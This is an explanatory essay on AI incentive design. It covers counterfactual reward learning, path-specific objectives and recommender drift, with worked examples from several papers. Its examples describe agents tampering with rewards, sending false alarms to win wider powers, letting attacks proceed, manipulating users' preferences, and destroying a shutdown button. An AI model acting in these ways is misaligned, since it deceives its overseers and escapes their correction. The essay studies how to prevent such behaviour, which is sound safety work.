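The method works more generally. Suppose that designers want an agent to maximise $R_1$ if $X$ happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't. They need two unriggable events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, that meet these conditions:

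- $Y_1$ is never more probable than $X$, and $Y_0$ is never more probable than the absence of $X$, whatever the agent does next.
- $Y_1$ is statistically independent of $R_1$, and $Y_0$ of $R_0$.
- The agent can never rule out both $Y_1$ and $Y_0$.

The agent then receives $I_{Y_0}R_0 + I_{Y_1}R_1$. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent maximises $R_1$ once $X$ has definitely happened, which makes $Y_0$ impossible, and $R_0$ once $X$ definitely hasn't happened. What the agent does afterwards therefore depends on the real event.

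The drawback is a much weaker reward. If a guest looked adult and got a wristband, the chance that a human has confirmed their age is only 2/299, so serving them is worth less than 0.007 points instead of 1. If the robot lost a hundredth of a point for each drink it poured, it would stop serving. The designers could multiply the bar reward by 100, but a robot that learned by trial and error would still learn from only one guest in a hundred. The checks must also stay unpredictable, because if the robot could tell that nobody had checked a particular guest, it would have no reason to serve or refuse them.

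### Learning a reward without choosing it

Many AIs learn what to pursue from the people around them instead of receiving a fixed reward. What those people say then determines how the AI is scored, which makes it a trigger variable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while pursuing it. The paper calls the learning uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover the reward but can't affect it.

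Their example is a goal in an envelope. If an AI must pursue the goal that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that goal was. If it must pursue the goal that will be there in an hour, it can write an easy one itself. If it must pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on, it can still put its own goal in the envelope, but that goal is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

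The same trick makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Let $P(R \mid h)$ be the original process, which gives the probability that $R$ is the right reward after a complete history $h$. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define, for each possible environment $\mu$,

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

This is what the original process would have concluded in that environment if the agent had followed the default policy. The agent only has to work out which environment it is in. (Counterfactual oracles, which answer questions and earn reward only when nobody reads the answer, are a relative of this idea.)

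Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where an agent can become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets 10 points for money, a doctor gets 1 point for a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 points. The agent learns which reward applies by visiting its mother or its father. One version of the agent treats the first answer it gets as final. The counterfactual version uses the default policy "go and ask the mother", so its reward is determined by what she would say.

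When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walks to the mother and then back to the money, scoring 9.5. It already knows her answer, but the answer doesn't count until it asks. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids them because, until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards. It goes to the money and scores 4.9 under this mixture. Judged by the mother's answer, it scores −0.1, while the counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. An agent that can influence its reward may therefore ask needless questions or refuse to ask necessary ones.

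Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses it, because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, an AI that couldn't change how often an officer declared emergencies might still gain by changing when the officer declared them.

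Armstrong explains in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) that such cases are fragile. If a robot thinks its mother and father are equally likely to say "banker", it can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask. Once it reads one parent's diary, the two probabilities will usually differ, and it can choose the parent more likely to give the answer it prefers. If the parents have agreed on an answer beforehand, the robot learns the same thing about both from the diary, so it still can't favour an answer by choosing whom to ask.

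### The diagram with two worlds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the counterfactual method as a causal influence diagram. They use a twin network, which has one copy of most nodes for what actually happens and another for what would have happened under the default policy. In simplified form:

```
actual action  → actual state                 → reward
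actual action  → actual change to reward function
default action → change that would have been made → reward
```

The agent's reward comes from applying the counterfactual world's reward function to the actual state. The causal diagram has no arrow from the agent's action into that world, so the agent has no control incentive on the counterfactual reward function. It may still have a reason to influence the actual reward function, to learn what the counterfactual one would have been. The proof assumes that the reward function doesn't affect the state of the world, carries no information about how the world works, and depends only on the state.

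In one example, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks. If it visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. It can also step on tiles that change the rewards directly. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to set both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. If the default policy is "go to the user and stay there", the counterfactual agent predicts that the user would have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds.

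Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. This is the same loss of control as in the wristband case. The problem is worst when the AI has done something unexpected, because people would then be correcting behaviour that the default policy never produced. They propose letting the user replace the learning process itself, and designing the agent to disregard the effect of such a change when it plans. They also warn that an agent with an incentive to learn its counterfactual reward might interrogate the user by force.

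For a real AI, someone has to estimate what would have happened. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn to do this if the causes that shape the reward function are learnable and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. There may also be no fact about people's values to learn. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post *Uninfluenceable agents* (2017) argued that long-term values don't exist in enough detail at the start, because people form them by reflecting over time.

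Even a perfect counterfactual only stops the AI from choosing its reward function, not from manipulating people to score well on it. Koen Holtman makes this objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper. If the reward counts how much a teacher smiles, the AI has a reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling, even if it can't change that rule.

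*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem when an AI serves the preferences that people would have had without it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a greatest ambition, to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it and would hate the life. Left alone, he would keep the ambition. An AI that serves it therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although this changes his preferences and makes him miserable. The paper adds that such an AI has no reason to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

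### An independent check in the emergency model

In the emergency model, the natural replacement for the officer's declaration $E$ is the event $Y$ that an independent check would have found an attack. The officer has to decide at once, but the check can happen after the day ends, when someone calculates the AI's score. Whether there was an attack is also a more definite fact than what someone values. For now, we assume that the check is always right and that the AI can't prevent attacks.

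If the designers replace $E$ with $Y$ throughout the score, wide powers score 9 in any attack and −8 on any quiet day, whatever the officer has declared. The AI can see whether there is an attack, so it uses wide powers exactly when there is one. It then scores 9 in an attack and 10 on a quiet day, whatever it reports, so even the smallest reward for accuracy makes it report honestly.

But the AI no longer waits for the officer to declare an emergency, so the declaration is now as irrelevant as the young-looking guest's wristband. Even after a true alarm, the officer fails to declare an emergency in one attack out of ten, and the AI uses wide powers anyway. The designers value that outcome at −11 instead of 2. Averaged over all days, the loss is 0.13 points, which lowers the value of honest reports from 9.83 to 9.70.

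The designers can restore the officer's authority by giving extra credit for wide powers only when both $E$ and $Y$ hold. If the officer has declared an emergency but the check finds no attack, wide powers score the same as narrow ones. If there is no declaration, using wide powers still loses 20 points.

| Score depends on | Quiet day: alarm | Quiet day: calm | Attack: alarm | Attack: calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
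| $E$ | 11.8 | 10 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| $Y$ | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| $E$ and $Y$ | 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 5.5 |

With both conditions, the AI still has a reason to give true warnings but gains nothing from false ones. It waits for a declaration and then uses wide powers against a real attack. The graph still has a path from report to declaration to score, so the graphical test still flags a possible control incentive on the declaration. Seeing that the incentive is now limited to real attacks requires checking the numbers.

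Under this rule, the officer can withhold wide powers but can't give the AI a reason to use them. If the officer declares an emergency because of intelligence about an attack expected tomorrow, a check for attacks today finds nothing, and the AI has nothing to gain from using its wide powers. The designers would have to define $Y$ broadly enough to cover every good reason for a declaration.

A real check would also make mistakes. If it wrongly finds an attack on a quiet day with probability $e$, a false alarm gains the AI

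$$0.9 \times 2 \times e = 1.8e$$

With $e$ at 0.1, the gain from a lie is 0.18 points. If the same check decides the accuracy reward, that reward must exceed 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.225, compared with 2.25 when the score depends on $E$ alone. On the rare quiet day when wide powers are worth 7 extra points, a lie gains 0.63 points instead of 6.3, so an accuracy reward of 5 is more than enough to offset it. If the check misses half of all attacks, though, a true alarm gains the AI 1.4 points instead of 2.8.

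These figures assume that the AI can't influence $e$. If it could plant evidence that always convinced the investigators, a false alarm would again be worth the full 1.8 points. The check must therefore rely on records that the AI can't tamper with, or the investigators must estimate what they would have found if the AI hadn't tampered with them.

The AI could also let a real attack go ahead, and in that case the choice of default policy matters. When wide powers score 11 in an attack, the AI scores more by allowing the attack (10.1 points) than by patching the weakness (9.5 points). Requiring $Y$ as well as $E$ doesn't change this, because the attack is real and the check detects it.

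The designers could instead define $Y$ as "a check would have found an attack if the AI had patched every weakness it could". The AI would then get no extra credit for wide powers when it could have prevented the attack. Leaving a weakness unpatched scores 2 points, so the AI patches it. Investigators would have to judge which attacks were preventable, which is harder than finding out whether an attack happened. If the AI failed to patch a weakness by mistake, an accuracy reward would still give it a reason to warn the officer, but the AI would have no reason to use its wide powers against the attack.

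## A robot that could push a person aside: path-specific objectives

A robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the robot goes the long way, most of the ice cream has melted by the time it arrives, and it earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10 points, but a person is standing on the path. The robot can push the person into a river and take the short way.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this example to explain how to stop an agent from treating some part of the world as a means to its reward. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. If a push does 11 points' worth of harm, the outcome is worth −1, and the long way would have been better. The push is also intentional by Ward and colleagues' test, because the robot wouldn't push someone who was certain to leave the path anyway.

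Subtracting 11 points for a push would work in this example. Farquhar and colleagues want a method for cases where nobody can specify such a penalty. The designers in the emergency model have this problem because they can't specify a penalty for the harm that false emergencies do.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

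They list several ways something can be subtle. Its values may have no ethical ranking, as with people's political views. A ranking may exist that the designers don't trust themselves to describe. The designers may have a good rule but no way to enforce it, for instance if the AI can rewrite the program that calculates its reward. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading program earned points for moving a market price. Or the designers may have divided up the work on purpose, as when judges apply the law as it stands and leave the political consequences to others.

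An officer's declaration of an emergency fits the last description well. The designers want the officer to decide when to declare one, rather than an AI with good views on the question, and they want the AI to influence the decision only by reporting what it sees. The declaration is also manipulable, because the officer believes most alarms.

### Counting every route but one

The method builds on path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. Medical researchers use them to measure how much of a treatment's effect runs through a particular channel. In the lecture example, a path-specific objective that left out attendance would count the 5 points that teaching in the hall gains from the format, but not the 6 it gains through attendance.

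To apply this to an agent, the designers pick a delicate variable $Z$ and a default action $\bar a$. They then score any other action $a$ in three steps:

1. Work out the value that $Z$ would have had if the agent had taken the default action. Call it $Z_{\bar a}$.
2. Let the agent take action $a$, and let the effects spread along every arrow except those that lead into $Z$.
3. Wherever something depends on $Z$, use $Z_{\bar a}$ instead.

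The path-specific effect is the resulting score minus the score under the default action:

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}} - U_{\bar a}$$

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent only needs to maximise the expected value of the nested counterfactual $U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$. If there are later decisions, the calculation assumes that the agent will follow its expected policy at each of them.

The control incentive disappears because $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on $a$, so under the new objective the agent can't change its score through $Z$. In the diagram for this objective, no arrow runs from the decision into $Z$, so the graphical test rules out the incentive whatever the parameter values. The decision still affects $Z$ in the real world, but the agent chooses its actions as if the decision had no effect on $Z$.

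In the robot example, Farquhar and colleagues hold the person's position at "on the path". The short way then earns nothing, even after a push, because the calculation still counts the person as standing there. The long way earns 1, so the robot takes it.

The given payoffs don't penalize the push or the time it takes, so pushing the person and *then* going the long way also scores 1. Any small penalty for delay breaks this tie. The tie matters in the emergency model, where the AI ends up with no reason to prefer a true report to a false one.

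The robot still takes account of where the person actually is, because it repeats the calculation at each decision and substitutes a value only for future positions. If the person has already fallen into the river for another reason, the robot takes the short way and earns 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a clumsy robot that acted at random with 10 per cent probability at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path. On average it earned 1.43 points, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 points for each push. A robot that refused the short way even after an accident would have done worse, because refusing would not undo the harm.

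A path-specific agent ignores its own future influence on a variable but can still respond to the variable's present value. This is an advantage over the policy counterfactual in the concert example, where the robot stopped responding to actual wristbands.

### Choosing what would have happened

The method needs an estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

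The most principled option is to choose a default policy that people trust and simulate how the variable would develop if the agent followed it. This requires a good model of the whole system. If the designers lack one, they can write a rule for how the variable tends to change on its own, given its present state. The crudest option is to assume that the variable stays the same, as the robot does in the example.

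The differences appear when the situation changes without the agent's help. Suppose the person on the path is about to finish a phone call and walk away. A robot that assumes the person's position is fixed has no reason to wait, so it takes the long way. With a default policy of "wait politely", or a rule that people usually move on after a minute, the robot would expect the path to clear. It would wait if the ice cream would last, and it would still gain nothing by pushing.

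Whichever method the designers choose, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. Otherwise the incentive returns through the estimate. In the emergency model, the designers might ask the officer after each alarm, "Would you have declared an emergency without the AI's report?" A frightening report could influence the officer's answer, which would give the AI a reason to write frightening reports.

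Several older proposals are special cases of path-specific objectives. An AI that serves a frozen model of its user's preferences has a path-specific objective with a fixed state, and counterfactual reward functions are path-specific objectives that use a default policy.

### An agent that is its own default

The closest ancestor is a forum post by Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits the idea to Chris Olah. Taylor has no separate default action. The ignored variable $B$ takes the value it would have under the agent's own way of acting. If $d$ and $d'$ are probability distributions over actions, the value of $d'$ judged against $d$ is

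$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

where $C$ is the outcome. A distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ does better when judged against it. In other words, the agent has no reason to change its behaviour once it takes $B$ as given.

Taylor illustrates this with an AI that can do one of four things: shut down, press its own shutdown button, make 10 paperclips (after which a human presses the button), or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If nobody presses the button, the score is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, shutting down scores 10, pressing the button scores 5, and the other two actions score 0.

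An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9 points. Taylor's agent has no single action that is stable. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed it would have done better to make paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, a human presses the button, and with the button pressed it would have done better to shut down. Its only stable choice is to toss a coin between the two. The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but it scores 0 however the coin lands, because it shuts down when the button is unpressed and makes paperclips when the button is pressed.

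A fixed default avoids this circularity. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, suggests using one, and the comments raise two problems with it. One is that if the default is to act at random, humans might never press the button in the imagined world. The AI would then be certain that nobody will press the real button, so it wouldn't look at it. Updating the estimate on what has actually happened so far fixes this, as the robot does with the person in the river.

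The other, more technical problem is that the reply works out the likely outcome *given that* the button is unpressed. An AI could exploit this by buying a lottery ticket and pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the calculation treats every ticket as a winner. The formula of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this problem because it *sets* the variable instead of conditioning on it, and setting the button to "unpressed" doesn't change the ticket's chance of winning.

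A nested counterfactual also lets the agent act on warning signs. A commenter on Taylor's post imagines a button that somebody presses if and only if a coin lands heads. The AI sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is useful if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is useful if it isn't. Taylor's agent ignores the coin, because it draws the button's value afresh, and always makes whichever item is worth more. In a structural model, the actual and imagined worlds share the same random inputs, so the coin lands the same way in both. The agent therefore makes a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, and still has no reason to interfere with the button.

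### What experiments can't supply

Nobody can observe what $Z$ would have been under an action the agent didn't take. For a problem with a single step, two experiments can replace the missing observation. In the emergency model, the designers could run drills in which the officer always gets a calm report, and count how often the officer declares an emergency. They could then set the declaration themselves after each kind of report and record the score. Combining the results gives the expected score they need if the random inputs are independent, which no experiment can test.

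Even this usually fails when there is more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues apply a theorem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005. The problem arises when the action affects a variable that then affects the score both by a route that counts and by one that doesn't.

For example, suppose an alarm makes staff search the network logs thoroughly, while a calm report leads only to a quick look. Finding the intruder would help the AI fight the attack, which should count towards its score, but it might also persuade the officer to declare an emergency, which shouldn't. To score an alarm, the designers need the result of the thorough search to assess the defence and the result of the quick look to work out what the officer would do. They can't observe both results on the same day, because only one of the searches takes place.

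Experiments might show that a thorough search finds the intruder in 60 per cent of attacks and a quick look in 20 per cent. They can't show how often both would have found the intruder in the same attack, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. If wide powers work better once staff have found the intruder, the score depends on that figure.

With a simulator, the designers can solve the problem by running the same attack twice with the same random numbers and changing only the report. Without one, they have to assume how the two results are related. If the results are independent, both searches succeed in 12 per cent of attacks. If a thorough search always finds whatever a quick look would have found, both succeed in 20 per cent. The second assumption sounds more plausible here, but no record of real attacks could confirm it.

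A poor estimate doesn't bring back the control incentive, as long as the AI's action doesn't affect the estimate. The AI may misjudge how useful its actions are, but it still gains nothing by influencing $Z$.

A mistake in the diagram is more serious. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts their reward. If an analyst applies the single-agent path test to each component separately, neither appears to have an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, so designers would see no path to cut. But the two components together do have this incentive, and the paper proves that the system can be modelled as a single agent that maximises the reward.

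### Calm as the default report

In the emergency model, the delicate variable is the declaration, and a report of calm is the natural default. The designers could train the AI in a simulator where it can send any report, but the officer always reacts as if it had reported calm. The officer then never declares an emergency on a quiet day and declares one in half of all attacks.

| The AI's score depends on | Quiet day: alarm | Quiet day: calm | Attack: alarm | Attack: calm |
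|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual declaration | 11.8 | 10 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| The declaration after a calm report | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The same, plus an accuracy reward $a$ | 10 | 10 + $a$ | 5.5 + $a$ | 5.5 |

The objective removes both the 1.8 points that the AI gained from a false alarm and the 2.8 points that it gained from a true one, because both gains came through the declaration. The AI is now indifferent between its reports, so its choice will depend on some accident of its training. The designers get 9.55 points a day if it always reports calm, but only 4.97 if it always sounds the alarm and the officer believes it.

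*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes the same problem in two small games. In one, a defender is strong nine times out of ten and can either hold its position or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if it is not attacked and 1 point for holding when strong or retreating when weak. An ordinary agent always holds its position, which deceives the opponent when the defender is weak. Under a path-specific objective that ignores the opponent's reaction, the defender can gain only the 1 point, so it behaves honestly and retreats when weak.

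In the other game, the agent sees a number and signals to a second player, who bets on what the number is. The agent earns points only through that bet. A path-specific objective therefore leaves the agent with nothing to gain, and it learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the method stops an agent from persuading and teaching people as well as from deceiving them. Their alternative checks each new policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. This produced honest and useful signals in both games, but the check went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

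The first game worked because it gave a separate point for suitable behaviour. An accuracy reward serves the same purpose in the emergency model. With the ordinary score, this reward had to exceed 1.8 points. Now any positive amount is enough, as long as the inquiry is right more often than it is wrong and nothing else about the report affects the score. The designers no longer need to know how much the AI would gain from wide powers, because a false alarm gains it nothing, even on the rare quiet day when those powers are worth 7 extra points. A small reward also gives the AI only a small reason to tamper with the inquiry.

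With honest reports, the designers get the full 9.83 points. The real officer hears the alarm and usually declares an emergency, and the AI responds to that actual declaration by using its wide powers. If the designers also replaced the declaration with "not declared" when the AI chose its powers, the AI would never use wide ones, and the value would fall to 9.2.

An alternative is to leave the score unchanged and give the officer an assistant that checks the AI's reports. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* points out that such assistants, when given to people who provide feedback to an AI, leave the control incentive in place. They make deception harder, but there is still a path from the AI's behaviour through the person to the reward.

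### When the AI could have prevented the attack

The choice of default made no difference to the reports, since any default gives both of them the same declaration. The default does matter when the AI can patch the weakness that attackers are using. As before, a patch lowers the score by 0.5 points and ends the attack. The AI's score for fighting an attack with wide powers is again $w$. An accuracy reward keeps the reports honest, and the AI earns it whether or not it patches.

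Suppose the default is to leave the attack alone and report calm. The officer would then have declared an emergency half the time, so the calculation uses that probability even after a patch. A patch therefore scores

$$0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 = 10.5$$

This includes some odd credit for using wide powers in an emergency that nobody would actually declare after a patch. Leaving the attack alone scores $0.5w + 1$, which is 5.5 when $w$ is 9.

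| Declaration used in the score | Patch | Leave, $w$ = 9 | Leave, $w$ = 11 | AI lets the attack come if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 9.5 | 8.3 | 10.1 | $w$ is above about 10.3 |
| As after a calm report and no patch | 10.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | $w$ is above 19 |
| Always "not declared" | 9.5 | 2 | 2 | never |

The path-specific objective prevents the failure that an accuracy reward alone could not prevent. The AI now patches the weakness when the designers carelessly set $w$ to 11.

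With calm as the default, the temptation returns if $w$ is above 19. The AI isn't using the declaration as a means in that case. It takes a 50 per cent chance of an emergency as given and wants an attack to fight in it, so the incentive runs through the attack. If $q$ is the probability that the officer would have declared an emergency anyway, the AI lets the attack come when

$$w > 4 + \frac{7.5}{q}$$

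The better the officer's other sources, the lower this threshold. With $q$ at 0.9 it is about 12.3.

If the designers also treated the attack as delicate, the AI would never prevent one. The calculation would assume that the attack goes ahead whatever the AI does, so a patch would lose 0.5 points and gain nothing. Fixing the declaration at "not declared" works better. A default policy of patching every weakness and reporting calm has the same effect, because the officer has nothing to react to when the AI has already stopped the attack.

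A drawback of fixing the declaration is that the AI's objective no longer counts how much its warnings help. Suppose a patch takes 4 points off the score instead of 0.5, perhaps because it shuts down a hospital's computers for an hour, and $w$ is back at 9. The designers would rather have the AI warn the officer and fight, which is worth 8.3 points to them, than patch for 6. With the declaration fixed at "not declared", the AI compares 6 with 2 and patches. With calm as the default, it compares 7 with 5.5 and also patches. If the patch took off 6 points, the AI with the calm default would leave the attack to the officer, while the AI with the fixed declaration would still patch. An AI with the ordinary score and an accuracy reward would choose correctly in all of these cases, but only if the designers had set $w$ correctly.

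### Not using a variable and not changing it

A path-specific objective gives the agent no reason either to change the delicate variable or to leave it alone. Other methods penalise change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting change for systems that affect what people want, such as recommenders. It compares people's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, and caps both the total shift and the shift in any single step. The caps apply whether the system causes the shift on purpose or by accident.

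In the emergency model, a cap on how far the AI may raise the probability of a declaration could, by luck, allow true alarms and block false ones. A true alarm raises the probability by 0.4 and a false one by 0.9, so a cap of 0.5 would allow only the true one. If the officer had no other sources, both would raise it by 0.9, and no cap could block the false alarm without also blocking the true one.

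This approach differs from adding a penalty for every declared emergency. With the ordinary score, a penalty of between 2 and 7 points makes the AI report honestly, because wide powers are then worth having only in an attack. Above 7 points, the AI reports calm during real attacks to stop the officer from declaring an emergency, so the penalty has changed the direction of the control incentive without removing it. On the rare quiet day when wide powers are worth as much as in an attack, no penalty makes the AI report honestly both then and during an attack.

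A path-specific objective needs no such tuning, but it doesn't protect the person on the path. Suppose pushing them also shook loose a coin worth 2 points. The path-specific robot would count 3 points for pushing, taking the coin and going the long way round, against 1 point for walking away. It would push, then find the short way open and take it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for variables that are stable, meaning that behaviour aimed at something else does them little harm.

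## A recommender and a game matchmaker: influence that remains as a side effect

A news recommender rewarded for clicks can earn more reward by learning what its readers like or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced a simulated news site where both are possible. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives, with the readers' interests as the delicate variable. The path-specific objective removed the recommender's incentive to change those interests, but they still changed.

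### A simulated news site

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. At every step a user arrives, the recommender sees the user's type and chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something, most likely a type of article that interests them. If the user is of type $x$ and the top article is of type $y$, then the loyalty $g$ and the interest $W$ change as follows:

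$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,y} \qquad\qquad W_{x,y} \leftarrow W_{x,y} + 0.003$$

Under the first rule, users who are shown what they like come back more often. Under the second, users grow more interested in whatever they see. This second rule stands in for the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a claim they have met before. The simulation then rescales the user type's interests so that their squares add up to 1, which means the others shrink when one grows. Krueger and colleagues call this setup "an extremely crude representation of reality".

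Twenty small neural networks learn to recommend articles, each on its own copy of the site. Each network is trained to predict the current click, which doesn't reward it for making users' later clicks easier to predict. But every ten steps, a method called population-based training replaces the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones. A network can be accurate because it has learned what its users click on or because it has made them more predictable, and this method rewards accuracy from either source.

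With this selection, the networks became accurate sooner, but the users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and a single user type typically came to dominate the site within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60 per cent. Below that level, selection was accompanied by less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly accurate networks can exploit the opportunity.

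### Scoring recommenders on unchanged readers

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a site may win loyal readers by serving them well but shouldn't try to change their tastes. They changed the score that decides which networks get copied, but not how each network learns. The new score depended on how well a network would have done if it had not affected its users' interests.

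The researchers tried their three kinds of estimate: users' initial interests, a rule by which each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at each step, and a simulation with random recommendations as the default policy. All three slowed the drift by about the same amount, the third slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Loyalty changed as quickly as before, as intended.

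Such a score can keep a recommender from choosing posts for their effect on readers' opinions. Suppose a site suggests five posts in a row, and a reader leaves after the first one they don't click on. Readers click on a cat post 50 per cent of the time and on a panda post 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who clicks on one panda post becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts then earn an average of 2 clicks, while five cat posts earn 0.97. If the score is calculated as if readers' opinions stayed the same, the panda posts earn only 0.66 clicks, so the recommender chooses cats.

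In the simulation, though, users' interests still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because users become more interested in anything they see. Suppose a user type is equally interested in sport and politics, at 0.71 each, and a recommender keeps showing it sport. After 200 articles, the update rule has raised its interest in sport to 0.90 and lowered its interest in politics to 0.43, regardless of why the recommender chose sport.

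An accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics most often, so it narrows their interests faster than a random one does. The path-specific score removes the extra drift that comes from rewarding predictable users, but it can't remove the drift that comes from giving users what they already like, because the recommender is meant to do that.

### Moving recommenders between sites

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, in which every network moves to the next copy of the site after each step. If a network makes its users more predictable, the benefit then goes to the network that replaces it.

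Context swapping worked well in a simpler test, where an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point on the current step but gains it a full point on the next. The designers want an agent that cares only about the current step, so it should never cooperate. Under population-based training with large populations, many agents learned to cooperate anyway. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, because the full point now went to whichever agent came next. It worked less well in some small populations, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

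On the news site, context swapping did little to reduce drift when combined with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the site diverge and the best recommendation on one may be wrong on another. Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping initially slowed the networks' learning, which in turn slowed the drift. Later, the varied experience made the networks more accurate, and the users' interests ended up drifting more. They also point out that each network eventually returns to an earlier site, so swapping only weakens the incentive.

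### What makes a variable stable

A stable variable is one that behaviour aimed at other things rarely harms. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes the AI's reason to look for those places, but it doesn't protect a box that would also break if somebody knocked it off a table.

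The same distinction applies in computing. If a program makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work, they are unlikely to erase it by accident, but a malicious intruder can still type the words. A password would stop the intruder as well. Path-specific objectives are most useful where a system can already withstand accidents but not deliberate attack.

Proving that a variable is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one example of innocent behaviour with bad results. Some behaviour can easily harm any delicate variable, and an agent might behave that way while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it is a reasonable assumption for a reward program that engineers can isolate, and perhaps for political opinions, which already withstand pressure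 from many sides. But they also imagine a reader who happens to find radicalising articles the most interesting, so that a recommender designed only to interest this reader would radicalise them.

The news site is unstable because its designers wrote the instability into the update rule. The experiment therefore shows that removing an incentive can leave much influence in place, but it doesn't show how much to expect with real readers.

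### The sword and the mace

Farquhar and colleagues link stability to a problem that Armstrong and Gorman identified in 2021. The problem is that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still systematically influence it, if the variable carries information about the agent's score. One example is a mobile game that sells weapons.

The game's AI chooses an opponent for each new player and earns whatever the player then spends. A longsword costs 5 dollars and a flashier sword, with flames and sound effects, costs 20 (the prices are invented). New players know that the two are equally good. If a player loses to a stronger opponent who has a longsword, the player buys a longsword. If the opponent has the flashy sword instead, the player wrongly concludes that the sword decided the fight and pays 20 dollars for one. The AI therefore has a reason to distort the player's ranking of the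 weapons.

To remove this reason, the designers score each match by what the player would have spent with their original ranking. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, and the matches differ only in how they affect the ranking, which the score now holds fixed. The AI predicts that the player would buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

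If the flashy sword were replaced with an equally flashy mace, a player who lost to the mace would overrate maces but also learn something about fighting with them, because people use maces differently from swords.

| Opponent's weapon | Player knows how to use | Player's ranking | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Equal | $5 |
| Mace | Maces | Mace is better | $20 |
| Mace | Maces | Equal (as the score requires) | Never observed |

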